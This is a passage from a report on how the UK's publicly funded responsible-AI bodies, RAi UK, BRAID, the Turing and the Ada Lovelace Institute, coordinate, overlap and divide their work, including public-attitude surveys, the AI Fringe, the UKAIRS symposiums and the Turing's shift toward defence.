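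O'Keeffe also argues that place affects how people think about AI. The study offers some support for this but cannot establish it. For example, Belfast's group included more people with experience of migration than the other two, so a difference between Belfast and Brixton could come from who took part. Ada did not try to recruit a representative sample, and had trouble finding men from poorer backgrounds. The study is more useful for explaining why people hold certain views than for showing how common those views are.

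### After the grant

The team presented its findings in Parliament on 26 March 2025, and to researchers in Sheffield two days later. In June, Davies and members of the People's Advisory Panel spoke at an online event (Davies, 2025, *Public Voices in AI webinar series*). Ahead of the government's spending review, the panel also wrote an article calling for the public to have more say over AI. RAi UK still offers the practical resources on its website.

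There is less evidence that the project changed policy. The clearest case of government using the project is the meeting between DSIT officials and the panel in November 2024, but it is not clear what the officials did with the advice. Oman and Cannizzaro listed the Cabinet Office and the Welsh Government as possible partners for later work. Responsible AI UK's 2025 annual report described the evidence on unequal harms as "intended to inform policy-making", but did not name a policy that the evidence had influenced.

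The surveys have reached a wider audience. Ada and the Turing's 2023 results went to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public Participation & Research*. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* cites the two institutes' survey work as evidence that people feel better about specific uses of AI with clear benefits. That report is about building trust to speed up adoption, whereas Ada uses the same research to argue for regulation.

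Ada and the Turing kept working together for at least a few months after the grant ended. In July 2025, researchers from both institutes published a chapter on AI and political views in NatCen's *British Social Attitudes* report (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025). About seven in ten people said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and NatCen noted that people across the political spectrum shared this view. The figures are so close to those from November 2024 that the chapter probably reuses the same survey. If so, it is evidence of continued collaboration, but not of funding for new joint fieldwork.

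The chapter appears to be the last joint publication so far. The wider partnership with Sheffield, UCL and Elgon left resources behind, but there is little sign of a successor project. Ada and the Turing are more likely to continue, because their survey work began before RAi UK existed. A third survey on the same two-year cycle would have taken place in late 2026, after the Turing had turned towards defence and national security. Ada has meanwhile published polling under its own name, in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, as TechRound reported.

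## How the bodies coordinate and where their work overlaps

In its first annual report, Responsible AI UK called the UK's responsible AI community "noticeably fragmented" and said its own role was "to convene, not to compete". It also promised to help avoid duplicated effort within the programme and across the field. When UKRI announced RAi UK's largest grants in May 2024, it said RAi UK was developing research to support work at the Turing, BRAID and the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

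RAi UK cannot entirely avoid competing with BRAID and the Turing. It recruits from the same academic community, and all three will probably ask UKRI for new money before the end of the decade. RAi UK has brought many people together, but there is much less evidence that the four bodies compare plans before they spend money.

### The Ecosystem Coordination Pillar

The Ecosystem Coordination Pillar, one of RAi UK's five divisions, is responsible for connecting the UK's publicly funded AI programmes. Gina Neff chairs its coordination group, according to Responsible AI UK's page *Professor Gina Neff*.

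RAi UK began with a large consultation between June and October 2023. It held open meetings in London, Belfast, Cardiff and Glasgow, and ran 22 roundtables. It used the results to choose three themes for its keystone projects, its largest grants: responsible use of AI by organisations, reducing harm, and international regulation. Other researchers therefore influenced what it funded, but the consultation did not address how RAi UK's budget should fit with BRAID's or the Turing's.

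In April 2024 RAi UK also hosted more than 80 people from UKRI's new AI research hubs and doctoral training centres. Themis Prodromakis of Edinburgh represented APRIL, a hub for AI in electronics. He later co-chaired the 2026 UK AI Research Symposium, so the contacts seem to have lasted.

What the pillar does now is less clear. Responsible AI UK published 2024–25 priorities for the other four pillars but not for this one. Responsible AI UK's *Our Pillars* still includes it, but the website's menu has only the other four. The group may still be active, since much of this work consists of meetings and phone calls that nobody writes up.

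RAi UK made Joel Fischer's Coordinating Keystone mainly responsible for avoiding duplication. The team planned to map responsible AI research, look for gaps, and hold "sandpits", intensive workshops where researchers form teams and design new projects. The first took place in June 2024 with 27 researchers, all from RAi UK's programme. It led to three projects, on robots in healthcare, artists' stories about AI, and cultural sensitivity in the instructions people give to AI systems.

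At least one of these, the project on artists' stories, became part of the Cornerstone programme. The *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* describes Cornerstone as postdoc-led research on emerging topics, and the description no longer mentions duplication. Cornerstone is probably a good way to support junior researchers, but it does not help RAi UK, BRAID and the Turing avoid funding the same thing.

RAi UK's survey of responsible AI training is the best example of it checking what already existed before deciding what to add. Its researchers searched Google using 17 variations of "responsible", 21 of "artificial intelligence" and 13 of "training", and found 250 resources. Many used "responsible AI" as a keyword but taught only technical material, and relatively few were for school teachers or health workers. RAi UK planned to fill some of these gaps through its six skills projects, several of which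 were for schools.

### People who belong to more than one body

Much of the coordination seems to happen through individuals. Jack Stilgoe, the coordination pillar's deputy chair, is also a fellow of the Turing. So is Shannon Vallor, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute. She also has roles at BRAID and Ada, so she is connected to every body except RAi UK.

Some researchers have had support from two of the programmes. Nick Bryan-Kinns of the University of the Arts London leads MusicRAI, an RAi UK project on bias in AI-generated music. In *New £2.4M Initiative Pairs Researchers, Firms for Responsible AI Use*, Carter also lists him among the first 17 BRAID fellows. Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads PROBabLE Futures, a keystone project on AI in law enforcement that received nearly £3.5 million from RAi UK. A few months before that award, a paper from the AI Fringe described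 Oswald as a senior research associate at the Turing.

These links are useful because each person can tell one body what another is planning. But Stilgoe and Vallor both work mainly for universities, and a fellowship at the Turing does not let them commit its staff or money. If either changes jobs, that link may be lost.

Coordinating through personal links also leaves gaps. Thirteen people wrote RAi UK's response to the government's consultation on copyright and AI. None was among BRAID's first 17 fellows, though two of those fellows, Pip Thornton and Paula Westenberger, had projects on copyright. BRAID may have responded separately, and ministers can benefit from hearing several views. Still, it is surprising that two public programmes with experts on the same question did not write a joint response.

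The best-documented joint effort between RAi UK and BRAID is Public Voices in AI, which both funded. Shared membership is a weaker link, since only three of the first 17 BRAID fellows came from RAi UK's eight universities, one each from Cambridge, King's and UCL.

### The AI Fringe

The AI Fringe was a series of public events in London and around the UK from 30 October to 3 November 2023. It ran alongside the government's AI Safety Summit and covered a wider range of concerns than the summit, which concentrated on the most advanced models. RAi UK was one of its founders. The listed partners included RAi UK, Ada and the Turing, but not BRAID.

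Afterwards the AI Fringe published a joint paper with separate sections for academia, civil society, industry and a panel of members of the public. RAi UK worked with the Turing to gather academics' views. Ada edited the civil society section, which drew on five other organisations.

The two sections made somewhat different recommendations. The academics wanted laws for particular settings, such as police use of AI, and better technical standards. The civil society groups wanted a comprehensive law that would let regulators demand information from AI companies and enforce decisions. They cited Ada and the Turing's survey as evidence that the public supports strong regulation. They also wanted the AI Safety Institute to study products in real use, because many risks appear only when a hospital or a government department adopts a system.

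The editors did not try to settle these differences. Each section set out what one group broadly agreed on, and no organisation had to endorse the whole paper. That made it easier for Ada, which campaigns for regulation, to publish alongside industry. It also meant the paper did not commit any of the partners to further joint work, though RAi UK did join a follow-up event for the AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

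### The UK AI Research Symposium

The UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS) is the largest regular meeting that RAi UK helps to run. RAi UK organised the first one, at Northumbria University in September 2025, with two UKRI research hubs (Responsible AI UK, 2025). One hub works on collective intelligence and the other on "edge AI", which runs on local devices instead of in distant data centres. RAi UK called the symposium the first event to bring UKRI-funded AI researchers together.

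People from 59 institutions attended. RAi UK gives the number of researchers as 340 in its annual report and 350 in its press release. About a third were postdoctoral researchers, 18% were students, 8% came from industry and 7% were full professors. Attendees presented more than 50 papers and 100 posters.

RAi UK's press release mentions no organising role for BRAID, the Turing or Ada. RAi UK's *UKAIRS* names the Turing, BRAID and RAi UK itself as key parts of UKRI's investment in AI, but this describes the field rather than listing contributors.

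The second symposium was in Edinburgh on 24 and 25 November 2026. According to the APRIL AI Hub, UKRI, RAi UK, the AI hubs and the doctoral training centres organised it. The hub's *UKAIRS 2026* (2026) names APRIL and the Generative AI Laboratory as the hosts, so BRAID was not a host even though the symposium was at its own university. UKAIRS's *Conference Committees* lists 37 steering committee members. At least five work for RAi UK, including Ramchurn and Neff, but neither of BRAID's directors is on the committee.

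The 2026 meeting connected the four bodies more than the first one did. UKAIRS's *Main Auditorium Sessions* lists a "community panel" that included Nayha Sethi of BRAID, Octavia Field Reid of Ada, and David Leslie and Christopher Burr of the Turing. Dawn Greenberg, head of AI and digital at AHRC, chaired it. RAi UK was among the organisers, so all four bodies took part in the event.

Westenberger, the BRAID fellow, spoke about copyright and cultural heritage in the same ordinary session as Joshua Krook of Southampton, who had worked on an RAi UK project about AI transparency.

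The symposium is still a weak tool for coordinating work on responsible AI. UKAIRS's *Call for Submissions* (2026) invited papers on six broad areas, including physics, medicine and manufacturing, and "responsible and ethical AI" was only one topic within one of these areas. The panel lasted an hour. People can find collaborators there, but RAi UK and BRAID would have to agree elsewhere on who funds what.

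### BRAID's study of the field

In June 2025, BRAID published its own account of why the field is divided, *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), as the first part of a two-part study. It traces the field's history and the changing meanings of "responsible AI", and examines which communities shaped the field, with particular attention to the arts and humanities.

Until 2017 "responsible AI" was a loose label, often used interchangeably with "AI ethics", "trustworthy AI" or "AI for good", according to km4s.ca's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025), a summary of the study. The history, which runs from the 1950s to generative AI, shows lasting divisions and missed connections between academic disciplines, between places, and between groups with an interest in AI. Tollon and Vallor drew seven lessons for policymakers and AI developers.

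The problem RAi UK describes is mostly practical. Many people work on responsible AI but do not know enough about each other, and RAi UK responds with meetings, networks and joint projects. Tollon and Vallor also describe a disagreement about ideas. If a computer scientist and a philosopher mean different things by "responsible", bringing them together will help only if they discuss the difference.

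A historical study is well suited to showing how such disagreements began, but it cannot measure the harm they do. Vallor also co-directs BRAID, so it is unsurprising that the study finds the contribution of the arts and humanities vital. That finding may still be right, but a historian without a stake in BRAID might have chosen different episodes.

RAi UK and BRAID both planned to survey responsible AI research. RAi UK had promised in its first annual report to map the field and share the results. The two surveys could complement each other, since RAi UK was more interested in current projects and BRAID in history and ideas, but planning them together would have made this easier to ensure.

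### What each body does

| Function | RAi UK | BRAID | The Turing | Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large grants | Three keystone projects of around £3.5m each | Three-year demonstrators | Grants to partner institutions | Not a main activity |
| Fellowships | Enterprise fellows, who develop products | About 25 fellows working with outside organisations | Fellows from universities, such as Stilgoe and Vallor | Partner for one BRAID fellow |
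| Arts and humanities | Several projects, including MusicRAI | Main purpose | Some work on data and culture | Arts workshops in community research |
| Skills | Six projects to develop courses and teaching materials | Fellowships on training for the BBC and for heritage workers | Ethics guidance for the public sector | Not a main activity |
| Public attitudes | Funder of Public Voices in AI | Smaller funder of the same project | National surveys with Ada | National surveys and community research |
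| Policy advice | Consultation responses and evidence to Parliament | Researchers in government and regulators | Guidance and research for government | Research and campaigning for regulation |

The bodies' work overlaps most in the arts, where RAi UK and BRAID both fund work on how AI affects creative people. For MusicRAI, Bryan-Kinns and colleagues tried to show that useful music generators do not need huge datasets, which tend to favour Western styles. They funded three small artistic projects on marginalised genres and held a workshop with more than 100 participants. For his BRAID fellowship, Bryan-Kinns worked with the BBC on generative AI that creative staff can understand. Another BRAID fellow, Martin Parker, studied who owns a distinctive sound once AI can copy it.

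These projects address different questions, so funding both does not pay for the same research twice. Bryan-Kinns could also use what he learned on one project in the other. The overlap is more likely to create extra work for applicants and partners. An arts organisation that wants help with AI can approach two public programmes, which have separate deadlines and forms, and it has no obvious way to tell which suits it better.

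The division is much clearer for large technical projects. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London leads AdSoLve, a keystone project that tests the limits of large language models in medicine and law. The project includes an evaluation benchmark that companies and charities can use to check models themselves. This work needs a large team with expertise in computer science, medicine and law. BRAID's awards are better suited to one researcher with a specific partner. Pieter Verdegem, for example, received one of its 12-month fellowships to work with Ofcom, the communications regulator (CAMRI, *Pieter Verdegem awarded British Academy/BRAID Innovation Fellowship, working with Ofcom*, 2025).

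The AI Security Institute has a narrower job than any of the four bodies. It concentrates on what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are, while RAi UK's AdSoLve and PROBabLE Futures projects examine what happens when doctors, judges and police officers use AI. This split is sensible, but it is a reason to doubt that RAi UK gives the institute much direct support. The closest connection is that Ramchurn was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 experts assessed the risks of advanced AI.

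### The Turing's change of direction

The Turing's move towards national resilience and defence could disrupt this division of work. Its previous remit covered almost any use of AI.

The institute continues to work on ethics. In November 2026 Leslie was still its director of ethics and responsible innovation research, and Burr led a theme called "trustworthy and assured AI", according to UKAIRS. "Assurance" means producing evidence that an AI system is safe, secure, fair and suitable for the decisions it will inform. One of Burr's projects applies assurance to digital twins, which are computer models that track a real object or system. This work fits the new mission well, since a network operator or a defence contractor needs such evidence before relying on AI.

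It is harder to tell how many people are left to do it. An earlier version of the UKAIRS programme listed only university posts for Leslie (Queen Mary) and Burr (York). Academics often have two jobs, so this does not mean that either had left the Turing. But an ethics team that depends on part-time leaders would be easier to shrink.

Work on culture looks more vulnerable. Sichani began a BRAID fellowship on heritage training with the Turing's Data/Culture team in November 2024. By 1 April, probably in 2025, the partnership had moved to The National Archives. The Turing's only partnership among the first 17 fellowships therefore lasted about five months. Sichani gives no reason for the move, which could have had many causes.

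No single organisation has taken over the Turing's broader work on ethics, though the National Archives took on one fellowship. RAi UK and BRAID were already funding similar research, so even without a formal handover they can cover some of the work the Turing gives up.

That is the best argument for the change. The Turing built its reputation in AI ethics before RAi UK or BRAID existed, and the UK may not need three national bodies that study the subject in general. By specialising, the institute could also bring its knowledge of ethics to defence and security, where mistakes can be especially serious and outsiders struggle to get access. UKRI's reviewers saw progress by November 2026, which gives the institute's new leaders some support.

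The main argument against the Turing giving up general work on ethics is that it is a standing institute, whereas RAi UK and BRAID depend on fixed-term grants. If the Turing stops this work and the two grants are not renewed, the UK will lose much of its publicly funded expertise in the area within a few years. Ada would remain, but it is smaller and spends much of its effort on policy. People who worry about surveillance may also be less willing to accept advice on ethics from an institute that works closely with the security services.

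The change may not reduce overlap either. RAi UK has planned an all-hands meeting on the responsible use of AI in critical national infrastructure, which is now one of the Turing's priorities. RAi UK also treats defence and security as one of its main sectors, although its largest project in that sector is about police and courts. Both bodies could easily approach the same energy companies and government departments.
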